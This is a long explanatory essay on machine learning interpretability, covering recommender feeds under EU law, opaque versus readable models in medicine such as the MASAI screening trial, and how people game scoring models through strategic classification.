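The post office doesn't necessarily have to interpret its machine. Counting errors by handwriting style would reveal the gap, and training on more samples of the neglected style might close it. If nobody had thought to count errors that way, an engineer who saw the machine reading a 1 with a long upstroke as a 7 might realise who writes it like that.

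### When low stakes rise

The consequences of a model's errors can become more serious even if the model stays the same. *Importance of Interpretability* points out that if Mike builds a business on his holiday predictions, errors could cost the business money, and the model might work worse for some people because of a racial bias it had learned. The model would have had that bias from the start, when only Mike's pride depended on the predictions. An exemption therefore covers only one use of a model, and anyone who finds a new use has to apply the test again.

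Developers may also need to understand a model even when its users don't. Peng writes that a lack of interpretability is fine until something goes wrong, when people need to know what to change. If a film service starts recommending horror films to children, complaints will reveal the fault but not its cause. This is a good reason for developers to have tools for inspecting their models, but not for giving every viewer an explanation of every recommendation. Developers can also find the cause of some faults by experiment, for example by removing an input and retraining the model.

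Small harms can also add up, either across many people or in one person. If a video feed wastes one minute a day for each of 100 million people, it wastes about 1.7 million hours a day, even though each person loses little. A single sad video is harmless to almost anyone, but hundreds of them may harm a depressed teenager, and assessing each error separately would miss that harm.

### Recommender systems

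A film recommender seems to pass the whole test, but a social media feed is a harder case. A bad film suggestion wastes a few seconds, the next click provides feedback, and the platform can test the model on the people who use it. Few people feel entitled to reasons for a film suggestion, and the platform only wants to forecast what they will watch. The feedback for a social media feed is mainly clicks and viewing time, and people may keep watching things that are bad for them. A feed may also change what its users want or believe, and a forecast of their next click does not measure that change.

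In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, published on 6 November 2026, the European Commission objected to the way TikTok's feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with. It considers this harmful when the videos concern subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that officials described the case as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. The findings are preliminary, and TikTok can contest them.

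TikTok acknowledged in its risk assessment that repeated viewing may harm people even if every video follows its rules. It rated the risk remaining after its safeguards as medium. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, notes that TikTok supported this rating with figures on how many rule-breaking videos it had removed. Those figures can't show whether TikTok is still showing someone a fifth permitted video on the same theme.

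Researchers disagree about how narrow the feed becomes. *ClipMind* (Gong, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) looked at interests in war and mental health and found no evidence of rabbit holes of extreme content. Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2025) found that feeds stayed broad, covering about 52 clusters of similar videos a day, although users spent half their time on just five. Neither result rules out the Commission's complaint, which is about repetition. Repetition can be harmful without the content becoming extreme, and a few vulnerable people may still get a narrow feed even if most do not.

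The harm may also be hard to reverse. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) found in *When 'For You' Isn't for You* that marking videos as "Not Interested", an option that is hard to find in the interface, was the most effective way to tell TikTok to stop showing a topic. Once accounts stopped signalling that they disliked a topic, it often dominated their feeds again.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence about politics. In a 2023 experiment, the researchers randomly assigned American users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks. Switching to the algorithm made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm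 off did not have the opposite effect because, according to the University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, people kept following accounts they had started to follow under the algorithm. Self-reported partisanship did not change.

Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no political effects from switching to a chronological feed. The X experiment suggests one reason, which is that an algorithmic feed's influence may persist after it is turned off. Turning it off would then show little change even if turning it on had an effect. Whether a move to the right is a harm depends on one's politics, but it is a significant consequence that clicks don't measure.

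Other ways of ranking posts can have different effects. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to rearrange people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. The 9,386 participants got either the normal feed or one of five alternatives, which promoted content such as constructive posts or reliable news. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That is tiny for one person, but the gap in the United States has grown by only about 0.6 points a year. Well-being and news knowledge did not detectably change.

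These studies are good evidence against treating every feed as low-stakes, but much weaker evidence that feeds need explanations. The researchers compared people with different feeds or observed what the feeds showed, and didn't have to interpret a platform's model. Isola likewise judges TikTok's safeguards by outcomes, meaning how often and for how long people get harmful runs of similar videos. Once TikTok's engineers have counted these runs, an explanation could help them find out why the runs occur.

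### The duty to explain a feed

EU law nevertheless requires some explanation. Article 27 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. Under Article 38, very large platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

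The rule for advertisements is stricter. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that Article 27 concerns how a recommender works in general, while Article 26 requires information about each advertisement, including the main parameters that determined who would see it. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed ad servers first among their examples of systems that need no explanation. A single advertisement is no more dangerous now than it was then, so the duty makes more sense as a right to reasons than as a way to prevent harmful errors.

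So far the explanations have given users little control over their recommendations. In 2024, *Navigating the Digital Services Act*, by Reviglio and Fabbri, found that Instagram and TikTok described what influenced their recommendations but didn't let users adjust those factors. Users could filter out certain words or hashtags, or switch to a feed without personalisation.

Some explanations have also been false. In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou tested TikTok with accounts that had never commented on anything. For 34% of the videos it showed them, TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" (cited in Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond the Checkbox*). This explanation wouldn't help someone who wanted fewer such videos, because they had never commented in the first place.

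The law also requires independent yearly audits of the largest platforms. When Solarova and colleagues examined the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, they found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. Auditors who rely on a platform's own account of its recommender may be checking one inaccurate statement against another. Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors simulate users and record what the platform shows them, which would test both the feed and the explanations.

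### Where the AI Act draws the line

Peng expected in 2017 that the division between models that need interpretability and models that don't would eventually disappear, but the EU AI Act writes a similar division into law. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans some practices, such as social scoring, and sets strict rules for high-risk uses, which include credit scoring, exam scoring and software that sorts job applications. Systems at the third level have limited transparency duties, and those at the fourth pose minimal or no risk. *Risk levels*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists spam filters, personalised product suggestions and computer games as applications that pose no particular risk.

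This four-level pyramid is a simplification, and Gil Gasiola argues in *Rebuilding the pyramid* that it doesn't classify systems comprehensively. But it shows roughly how the Act treats the two exemptions. The Act has something like an exemption for low stakes but no general exemption for validated systems, so a bank can't get its credit model out of the high-risk category by testing it well. Because the categories depend on use, a harmless model can become high-risk if someone uses it to choose between job applicants.

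The AI Act deals less well with small harms that add up. Reviglio and Fabbri point out that it treats recommenders as minimal-risk, while the Digital Services Act treats their design as a possible source of risk to elections, minors and mental health. The European Parliament's draft of the AI Act listed social media recommenders as high-risk, but the final version did not. The Digital Services Act partly makes up for this by requiring very large platforms to assess and reduce these risks. A smaller platform with an equally repetitive feed doesn't have to make that assessment, and its users may get only the general description that Article 27 of the same law requires.

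## Can testing replace explanation when the stakes are high?

Unlike the AI Act, medicine has long accepted good test results in place of an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. The philosopher Alex John London used these examples in 2019 to argue that medicine should judge opaque models by trials too. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued instead that high-stakes decisions call for models people can understand, and that a black box with an explanation attached is a poor substitute.

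### The case for testing

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, and Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, both discuss London's argument before criticising it. It runs roughly like this:

1. Doctors often learn that a treatment works long before they learn why.
2. Explanations based on such incomplete knowledge can be convincing and wrong.
3. A trial shows whether patients do better, whether or not anyone's theory is right.
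4. If an opaque model makes fewer mistakes than a readable one, choosing the readable one harms some patients, and only a comparable benefit could justify that.

Breast cancer surgery illustrates the danger of relying on theory. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that they were wrong, but by then many women had undergone a more damaging operation than they needed.

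Suppose 600 people in a screening programme have a disease. An opaque model finds 540 of them and a readable model finds 510, with the same number of false alarms. Choosing the readable model leaves 30 more people undiagnosed. London wrote that "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit makes up for the missed diagnoses.

Grote summarises a related view from 2021, in which Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma argued that a doctor can be justified in believing a model's output if a reliable process produced it. Four kinds of evidence can show that the process is reliable: checks that the software works as intended, tests of whether its results hold up when conditions change, its record of successes and failures in use, and the judgement of experts. Grote likes the list but considers it too vague to apply, because it doesn't specify how accurate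 or robust a medical model has to be. Durán and Jongsma define a reliable model as one that is more likely to be right than an unreliable one. Grote objects that a model could meet this standard just by being slightly better than a poor predecessor.

Explanations may also falsely reassure doctors, as Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist who works on health, argued in a 2020 talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*. She thought doctors would do better to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for example because its training data included few patients like theirs. In 2021, she and her colleagues argued that current explanations give false reassurance about individual patients. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* quotes Babic and colleagues, who call what doctors get from post-hoc explanations "ersatz understanding".

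Medical images provide some of the best evidence for this worry. A common post-hoc method, the saliency map, highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the model. Grote describes a test by Adebayo and colleagues, who compared maps of a trained network with maps of an untrained one with random weights. With several popular methods, the maps often looked the same. A radiologist can't use such a map to check whether the network has learned to recognise tumours, since it would look much the same if the network had learned nothing. Other researchers later found the same problem in models for medical diagnosis. Even an accurate map shows only which parts of the image influenced the model, so a radiologist whose reading of a shadow differs from the model's can't tell from the map which reading is correct.

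### The Swedish screening trial

A Swedish trial called MASAI tested an opaque system on more than 100,000 women. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the system's software, Transpara, as a convolutional neural network, a type of model widely used for images. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson reported the trial's final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

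Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two procedures. In the usual procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, the AI gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. These cancers are often aggressive, and radiologists could have spotted some of them earlier. The researchers decided in advance to consider the AI procedure no worse than the usual one if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher.

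These are the main results, with counts from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026):

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Large interval cancers | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of an aggressive subtype | 43 | 59 |
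| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but a difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. Since 18% is within the 20% limit, the AI procedure narrowly passed. ecancer presents the 12% as an established reduction, which the figures don't support.

Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that radiologists found at screening, was significantly higher with the AI procedure (80.5%) than without it (73.8%). Most of this gain came from the 76 additional cancers that radiologists found at screening, rather than from the drop in interval cancers. If each group had had 93 interval cancers, sensitivity with AI would still have been 78.4%.

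Only 11 fewer cancers appeared in the next two years. Chance may account for some of the other 65. Some would probably have been found at a later screening, and finding them early may save lives. Others might never have made anyone ill, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. The trial can't show how many there were of each because, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, it measured neither deaths nor overdiagnosis.

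The benefit to the health service is clearer. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the AI procedure cut the work of reading mammograms by 44%, which matters because radiologists are in short supply. A procedure that finds at least as many cancers with much less reading is worth having, even if it turns out not to reduce interval cancers.

MASAI also addresses a common objection to opaque systems, that doctors will rely on them too much. The researchers tested radiologists using the AI, so the results already include any mistakes the radiologists made by trusting it. A study of the model's accuracy alone could not have measured those mistakes.

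Still, the AI gave the radiologists a score and sometimes also marked areas, which they could look at and judge for themselves. The trial shows that they didn't need to understand the network's calculations, but it didn't test whether they would have done as well without the marks, or with a more interpretable model.

### What a trial leaves open

Grote thinks trial results carry over less well for models than for drugs, because a drug's chemistry is the same in every hospital, while a model's inputs depend on the local cameras, the staff who use them and the patients. A model may therefore fail even in another hospital in the same city, he argues. He cites a system for detecting eye disease in people with diabetes that outperformed specialists during development, but couldn't grade many of the images at a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor.

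MASAI tested one AI system with one type of mammography machine in one country. The radiologists had moderate to high experience, so less experienced ones might do worse. The researchers didn't collect information on race or ethnicity, so nobody can use the trial to check whether the AI works equally well across those groups. Britain's National Health Service has begun recruiting for another trial of AI-assisted screening, EDITH, which will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

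Software also changes faster than trials can test it. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared it with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. Both gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers. Even if the update is an improvement, a clinic that installs it is not quite following the procedure that the trial tested, because MASAI's rules use the score to determine whether a second radiologist reads the mammogram.

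Developers cannot repeat a trial like MASAI for every update, because it took almost five years from the first participant to the final results. They have to rely on quicker tests with past cases, which can miss faults that the past cases share. DeGrave and colleagues found that many models for detecting Covid-19 in chest X-rays had achieved high accuracy partly by using text printed on the images or the position of patients' shoulders. As with the wolves in the snow, an explanation can help developers notice such a fault. They can see the problem in a saliency map that highlights the printed text, even if the map would not help a doctor with a patient. Ghassemi has doubts about explanations at the bedside, but she also wants auditors to use them to look for flaws.

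But some failures come from too little testing, and explanations would probably not have prevented them. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw one alert at a time, so they couldn't judge the overall pattern. A plausible reason attached to each alert might have made them even less likely to suspect a problem.

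A trial also measures averages, and an average benefit can hide harm to particular patients. In a small British experiment, screening readers found fewer of the cancers the AI had missed when they used it than when they worked alone. The MASAI trial can't show whether the AI is right about a particular woman with a score of 3. Drug trials also have this limitation, and doctors still prescribe based on averages. The limitation is a reason to let doctors overrule the model, but not much of a reason to reject it.

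### The case for readable models

Rudin objects to post-hoc explanations mainly because they must sometimes be wrong. If an explanation matched a black box perfectly, people could use the explanation instead of the black box. If it matches in 90% of cases, the user usually can't tell which 10% it gets wrong.

An explanation can predict a model's outputs correctly and still be false. Courts in the United States use a secret risk score called COMPAS to help judge whether someone will be arrested again. Suppose such a score uses age and criminal record but not race. Because age and criminal record are correlated with race in the data, a second model built to explain the score could imitate it fairly well with a rule based on race. The explanation given to a defendant would then be "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black," although the score did not use race.

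This is a serious problem for explanations that try to imitate a whole model, but not all explanations do. When a bank tells an applicant that lower card use would have raised their score to 506, it can run the model to confirm that this is exactly true, though the statement reveals little about the rest of the model. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make doctors more accurate and help them justify their decisions.

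Rudin also argues that, whether or not explanations are faithful, a complicated or secret model makes it harder for people to enter information correctly and to combine the output with what they know. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If staff enter each one wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 3% for a model that needs three pieces. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, which judges are supposed to consider separately. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know it is left out. They would see the omission if they could read the model, but without that, they may assume the score already includes the charge and give the charge too little weight.

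Doctors face the same difficulty whenever they know something about a patient that may not be in the records. They can't sensibly combine it with a risk estimate unless they know whether the model already accounts for it. A trial can show how well doctors do this on average, but not how much a doctor should adjust the estimate for a particular patient. This seems to be the best reason to want a readable model even after a successful trial.

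Hatherley and colleagues argue that a less accurate readable model can sometimes be better for patients, because doctors may ignore advice they don't understand. Suppose doctors working alone are right in 80% of cases, an opaque model in 92% and a readable one in 88%. If doctors follow the opaque model in half of cases, without being able to tell when it is right, they will be right 86% of the time. If they follow the readable model in 90% of cases, they will be right 87.2% of the time. The opaque model does better only if doctors follow it in more than 60% of cases.

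Doctors using a model can do worse than the model does alone. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Doctors who could consult GPT-4, a language model that newer ones have since surpassed, scored 76%, compared with 74% for those who couldn't. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. But users can get reasons in plain language from GPT-4 by asking, so a lack of explanations was probably not the main obstacle. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments, people estimating flat prices also followed a readable model no more closely than a black box.

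Hatherley and colleagues are right that accuracy doesn't guarantee better health. London would agree, since he wanted trials to measure what happens to patients. Hatherley and colleagues' argument is a good reason to include doctors in those trials, but it doesn't show whether patients would do better with a readable model or an opaque one. For any particular task, researchers could find out by randomly assigning doctors to use one or the other.

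### Do readable models cost accuracy?

London's charge of lethal prejudice assumes that readable models are less accurate, but Rudin calls it a myth that they must be. Her theoretical argument concerns what she calls the Rashomon set, which is all the models that are nearly as accurate as the best one on a given dataset. If the best model's error rate is *e* and people accept a small extra error *ε*, the set contains every model with an error rate of at most *e* + *ε*.

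Limited data can't single out one correct model, so many different models may fit it almost equally well. The larger this set of models, and the more their predictions differ, the more likely it is that some simple model closely approximates at least one of them and is therefore nearly as accurate as the best. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the set for the lender's data includes Chen and colleagues' readable model, XGBoost and the best neural network.

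Rudin offers this as a reason to expect accurate readable models in many fields, not as a proof that one always exists. Even when one exists, finding it can be a very hard computing problem. CORELS, an algorithm she helped develop, searches for the short list of rules with the best balance of accuracy and length. On records from Broward County in Florida, it produced three rules based on age, sex and number of past offences that predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS. However, experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching it is easier than matching the best neural network. More persuasively, Rudin cites research in which standard machine learning methods also did no better than readable ones at this task.

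Readable models can be more accurate because people can use them to find errors in the data. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, using records from as far back as the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. The team made much larger gains by reading the models to find and correct errors in the data, which would have been harder with a black box.

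All of these examples use tables of meaningful facts, such as someone's age or the year a cable was laid. Even with such data, readable models are sometimes less accurate. The pneumonia researchers gave up nine percentage points of ranking accuracy when they chose logistic regression over neural networks. A difference too small to detect in a test can also matter. With the 420 cancers in MASAI's AI group, one percentage point of sensitivity is about four women.

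Images are harder, because a reader can't interpret single pixels. Rudin proposes a neural network that compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. To identify a bird, it might match the head to one sparrow's and the feathers to another's, then add up the similarities. Users can see these comparisons, which are part of the network's actual calculation. Such networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they were based on. But the network also learns what counts as similar, and nobody can interpret that part. A radiologist would see which earlier tumour the model had matched to a shadow, but not why the two scored as similar.

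Grote thinks simple models may not be feasible for much of medicine, where almost all the recent breakthroughs have come from deep learning. He considers partly readable networks more promising and discusses one for mammograms that Barnett and colleagues built to imitate how radiologists compare cases. There isn't yet a readable alternative for text.

Simple models may also be no easier for people to understand. In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell and colleagues tested this with models for two public policy problems, checking, for example, whether people could predict a model's output or name its most important input. People understood the black-box models about as well as the readable ones, possibly because extra information about a model confused them. This weakens the case for giving readable models to every user, but not for giving them to specialists looking for faults.

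Rudin proposed a rule that could settle many of these arguments case by case. For certain high-stakes decisions, it would ban black boxes wherever a readable model performed equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduced a black box to report how accurate readable methods were on the same task. London's supporters have good reason to welcome the weaker version, because the reports would show how much accuracy patients would lose if a readable model were used instead.

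### When each argument holds

Testing can replace explanation when a trial has measured an outcome that matters to patients, under conditions close to those in which doctors will use the model, and when someone keeps checking the results as the software, machines and patients change. The opaque model should also perform clearly better than any interpretable one. Breast screening comes close to meeting these conditions, since radiologists can examine what the AI marks and clinics learn within a few years which cancers they missed. Clinics that install a new version of the software without monitoring its results can't rely on the MASAI trial to justify using it.

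Rudin's argument fits lending much better. The data are a table of meaningful facts, the readable models are about as accurate as the black boxes, and lenders owe applicants reasons. A proper trial would also be expensive, because the lender would have to lend to people it expects to default and wait two years for the results.

A model that predicts sepsis from hospital records is a harder case, because doctors know things about their patients that the records leave out. If an opaque model saves more lives in a trial than the best interpretable one, the hospital should use it and keep testing it. If the trial finds no clear difference, the interpretable model is the better choice, because staff are more likely to work out what went wrong when it starts to fail.

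## How can people use an explanation to game a model?

*Importance of Interpretability* gives the example of a lender whose model takes points off anyone with more than two credit cards. An applicant with three cards who learns this can return one before applying and get a new one after the bank approves the loan. This raises the applicant's score without making them more likely to repay.

This applicant is gaming the model, which means changing one's inputs to get a better decision without becoming more deserving of it. Another applicant might learn that late payments lower the score and start paying every bill on time. If the habit lasts, the loan is safer. This is improvement, a change in one's inputs that also improves the true outcome. Both applicants used an explanation to raise their scores, and neither lied. They differ in whether they became more likely to repay, which the lender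 can't observe when it decides.

### A cutoff of 600

In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) give a similar example about schools. Children from homes with many books tend to do better at school, so a school might use the number of books to choose its pupils. Parents who knew this could fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

Hardt and colleagues describe gaming as a game between a decision-maker and the people it judges:

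1. The decision-maker publishes a rule.
2. Each person finds the cheapest change to their inputs that would get them accepted, and makes it if the gain exceeds the cost.
3. The decision-maker applies the rule to the changed inputs. It succeeds if the decision is right for the person's original inputs.

The decision-maker knows how people will respond, so it can allow for this when it chooses the rule. Research on such models is called strategic classification.

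Here is an example with invented figures. A lender wants to accept everyone who would score at least 600 without gaming. A loan is worth 100 to each applicant, and each extra point costs an applicant 2 in money or trouble, so nobody will buy more than 50 points. If the lender publishes a cutoff of 600, everyone who starts within 50 points of it will game their way in. (Someone who starts at exactly 550 only breaks even. Hardt and colleagues assume that such a person does nothing, but the round numbers here assume that they make the change.)

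The lender can respond by raising the cutoff:

| Published cutoff | Lowest starting score that gets a loan | What an applicant who starts at 560 does | What an applicant who starts at 620 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 550 | Spends 80 and gets the loan | Spends nothing and gets the loan |
| 625 | 575 | Gives up | Spends 10 and gets the loan |
| 650 | 600 | Gives up | Spends 60 and gets the loan |

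With a cutoff of 650, the lender again accepts only the people who began at 600 or above. But now good applicants, rather than weak ones, game the model, and an applicant at 620 who refuses to do so doesn't get a loan. The example also assumes that everyone knows the cutoff, an assumption that *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) drops.

Real models have many inputs, and some are easier to change than others. Hardt and colleagues proved that if improving each input takes a fixed amount of effort per unit, and making it worse takes none, then a rule that weights each input by its effort per unit is optimal for the lender. The lender needs past outcomes only to set the cutoff. An input that takes no effort to change gets no weight, however well it predicted repayment before people knew about the rule. When effort follows no such pattern, no efficient algorithm can always find even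 a nearly optimal rule, unless P = NP.

Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian website, half of them spam. A spammer can easily add words to a message, but removing the web link may defeat its purpose, so they treated links as ten times as hard to change as length. Their rule outperformed a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and they had misjudged how hard each feature was to change. Combining the two often worked better still. However, they calculated how spammers would respond instead of observing them, so the experiment doesn't show that real spammers behave this way.

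### Who pays for a higher cutoff

The applicant at 620 would have repaid anyway, and spends 60 only because other people might game the model. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the average of this kind of cost the *social burden*. To calculate it, they take everyone who would repay, find the cheapest change that would get each of them accepted, and average the costs, whether or not people would choose to pay them. Suppose two applicants who would both repay start at 590 and 620. With a cutoff of 600, the first needs to spend 20 and the second nothing, an average of 10. With a cutoff of 650, they need to spend 120 and 60, an average of 90.

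Milli and colleagues proved that when people game a model, the lender can't improve on the accuracy of its ordinary cutoff without increasing the social burden. The proof assumes that looking like a better borrower always costs something, that looking much better costs more, and that looking worse is free. The lender can still choose a compromise, such as the cutoff of 625 in the table. Earlier researchers had mostly looked for the most accurate rule and ignored what good applicants would have to spend.

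The burden is heavier for people who must pay more to raise their scores. Suppose a second group of applicants pays 4 per point, perhaps because they have no savings to pay down a card, and so can afford only 25 points. If the cutoff is 650, the lender turns away members of this group who start between 600 and 624, although it wanted to accept them. A cutoff of 625 would let them in, but it would also let in people from the first group who start between 575 and 599, whom the lender wanted to reject. With any cutoff in between, the lender would wrongly reject some of the second group and wrongly accept some of the first.

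*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) proves that subsidizing the second group's costs can leave some people in both groups worse off and nobody in either group better off. Suppose the lender here has chosen a cutoff of 625, the highest that everyone who starts at 600 can afford to reach. It then pays part of the second group's costs, so that each point costs them 2.5 and they can afford 40 points. The lender can now raise the cutoff to 640 without losing any good applicants. A member of the second group who starts at 610 now spends 75 instead of 60, and someone in the first group with the same score spends 60 instead of 30. Only the lender benefits, because it accepts fewer weak applicants from the first group.

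A group can also bear more of the burden because its good applicants start with lower scores. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. If gaining a point is equally hard for everyone, raising the cutoff therefore widens the gap between the two groups' burdens. The gap grows faster if gaining points is also harder for Black borrowers, which Milli and colleagues think plausible because lower wages make it harder to reduce debt. They used real scores but assumed how hard it is to gain each point.

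Accepting an equal share of each group might not solve the problem. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) points out that a group's burden depends on how far its rejected members are from the cutoff, and this distance can stay large even when acceptance rates are equal.

### When changing one's inputs is improvement

In the example of the 600-point lender, everything applicants spend on gaining points is wasted. Milli and colleagues assume this too, but note that the burden might be acceptable if the effort made weak applicants better borrowers. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) asked when a rule can encourage useful effort.

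In their main example, a teacher grades students on a test and on homework. An hour spent finding ways to cheat on the test adds 3 marks to the test, an hour of copying homework answers adds 3 marks to the homework, and an hour of studying adds 2 marks to each. If only the test counts, a student who cares only about the grade will cheat, because cheating raises the test mark faster than studying does.

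If the test and the homework both count, a student would have to spend 40 minutes cheating on the test and another 40 minutes copying homework to get the same marks as from an hour of studying, so studying is now quicker. If marks rise in proportion to effort, the student will spend all their time studying as long as the test counts for between one third and two thirds of the grade. The teacher can therefore reward learning even without being able to detect cheating.

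This doesn't always work. If an hour of studying added only 1 mark to each, the student could get the same marks from 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, with 20 minutes left over. No grading scheme that rewards higher marks could then persuade the student to study. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that if any such scheme can encourage a particular mix of efforts, a weighted sum of the marks can too. A scorecard is also a weighted sum, so a lender would not need a more complicated model to encourage the same efforts.

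They suggest that review websites could use the same idea. A restaurant can pay for fake reviews or fake visits, but serving better food earns it more real reviews and visits. If a website ranks restaurants by both, cooking well becomes a better investment.

Improving also has an advantage over gaming when the same people apply repeatedly. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) describes work by Harris and colleagues in which real improvements last from one decision to the next but gaming has to start again each time. The decision-maker can then encourage a wider range of good behaviour. Suppose an applicant is 40 points short of the cutoff, and gaming costs 2 per point at every application while a permanent improvement costs 5 per point. Gaming costs 80 per loan and improving costs 200 in total, so gaming is cheaper for someone who wants two loans, but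 improving is cheaper for someone who wants three. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) compares the two approaches over an endless series of screenings, and in its simulations people did best if they never gamed. Many borrowers are less patient, or need the first loan too urgently to improve first.

### Why good incentives require causal knowledge

The teacher knows that studying produces learning and copying doesn't, but other decision-makers may not know which efforts to reward. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, imagine a company that hires programmers partly on how much they have contributed to open-source software. Being skilled may lead programmers to contribute more, or contributing may have made them skilled. In either case, the company's records will show that people who contribute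 more are better programmers. But rewarding contributions will make applicants more skilled only if contributing teaches them something.

Miller and colleagues measure what a rule encourages by comparing the average true outcome before and after people respond to it:

improvement = average outcome after people respond − average outcome before

The rule counts as encouraging improvement if the result is positive, and gaming otherwise. Because the result is an average, a rule can count as encouraging improvement even if some people game it.

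Miller and colleagues proved that anyone who can reliably design rules that encourage improvement must also be able to work out what causes what. Suppose a procedure could take any set of records, along with how hard each input is to change, and either produce such a rule or report that none exists. Someone could give it the programmers' records and specify that people can change only their contributions. If it found a rule that raised skill, contributing must cause skill. If it found none, skill must cause contributing, assuming that no hidden factor causes both. Repeating this for every pair of linked facts would reveal the direction of every link. Records alone generally don't contain this information, so a procedure that used only records could not always succeed. Experiments could supply the missing information, and Miller and colleagues stress that they have not shown the task to be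 impossible.

A lender can't avoid this problem just by checking whether its inputs are causes. Exam marks don't cause knowledge, but if cheating is difficult enough, studying is the easiest way to raise them. Miller and colleagues give a mathematical example in which a rule uses only a proxy and still encourages improvement, because changing the cause and the proxy together is easier than faking the proxy alone. To predict the effect of a rule, the lender needs to know both what causes repayment and how difficult each change would be.

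### Can people game a causal feature?

*Importance of Interpretability* claims that people can game a model only if its inputs are proxies, and recommends using causal features whenever possible. This is partly true, because if an input causes repayment and a loan applicant actually changes it, the chance of repayment changes too.

An applicant can also lie. Suppose a higher income makes people more likely to repay. Someone who earns €2,500 a month but writes €4,000 on the form gets a better score without becoming any more likely to repay. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) points out that people can misreport even facts they can't change, such as their height.

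Cofone and Strandburg treat all input data as a proxy for the facts it describes, so the income on the form is a proxy for the applicant's real income. This view could be used to defend the original claim, but it means that every model relies on proxies and a lender can't follow the advice to use only causal features. The lender can instead check what applicants tell it. Cofone and Strandburg expect false inputs to be a minor problem, because decision-makers can get data from third parties and most people would find it too difficult to break into a credit agency's database. This is more convincing for payment records than for CVs or the income of someone who is self-employed.

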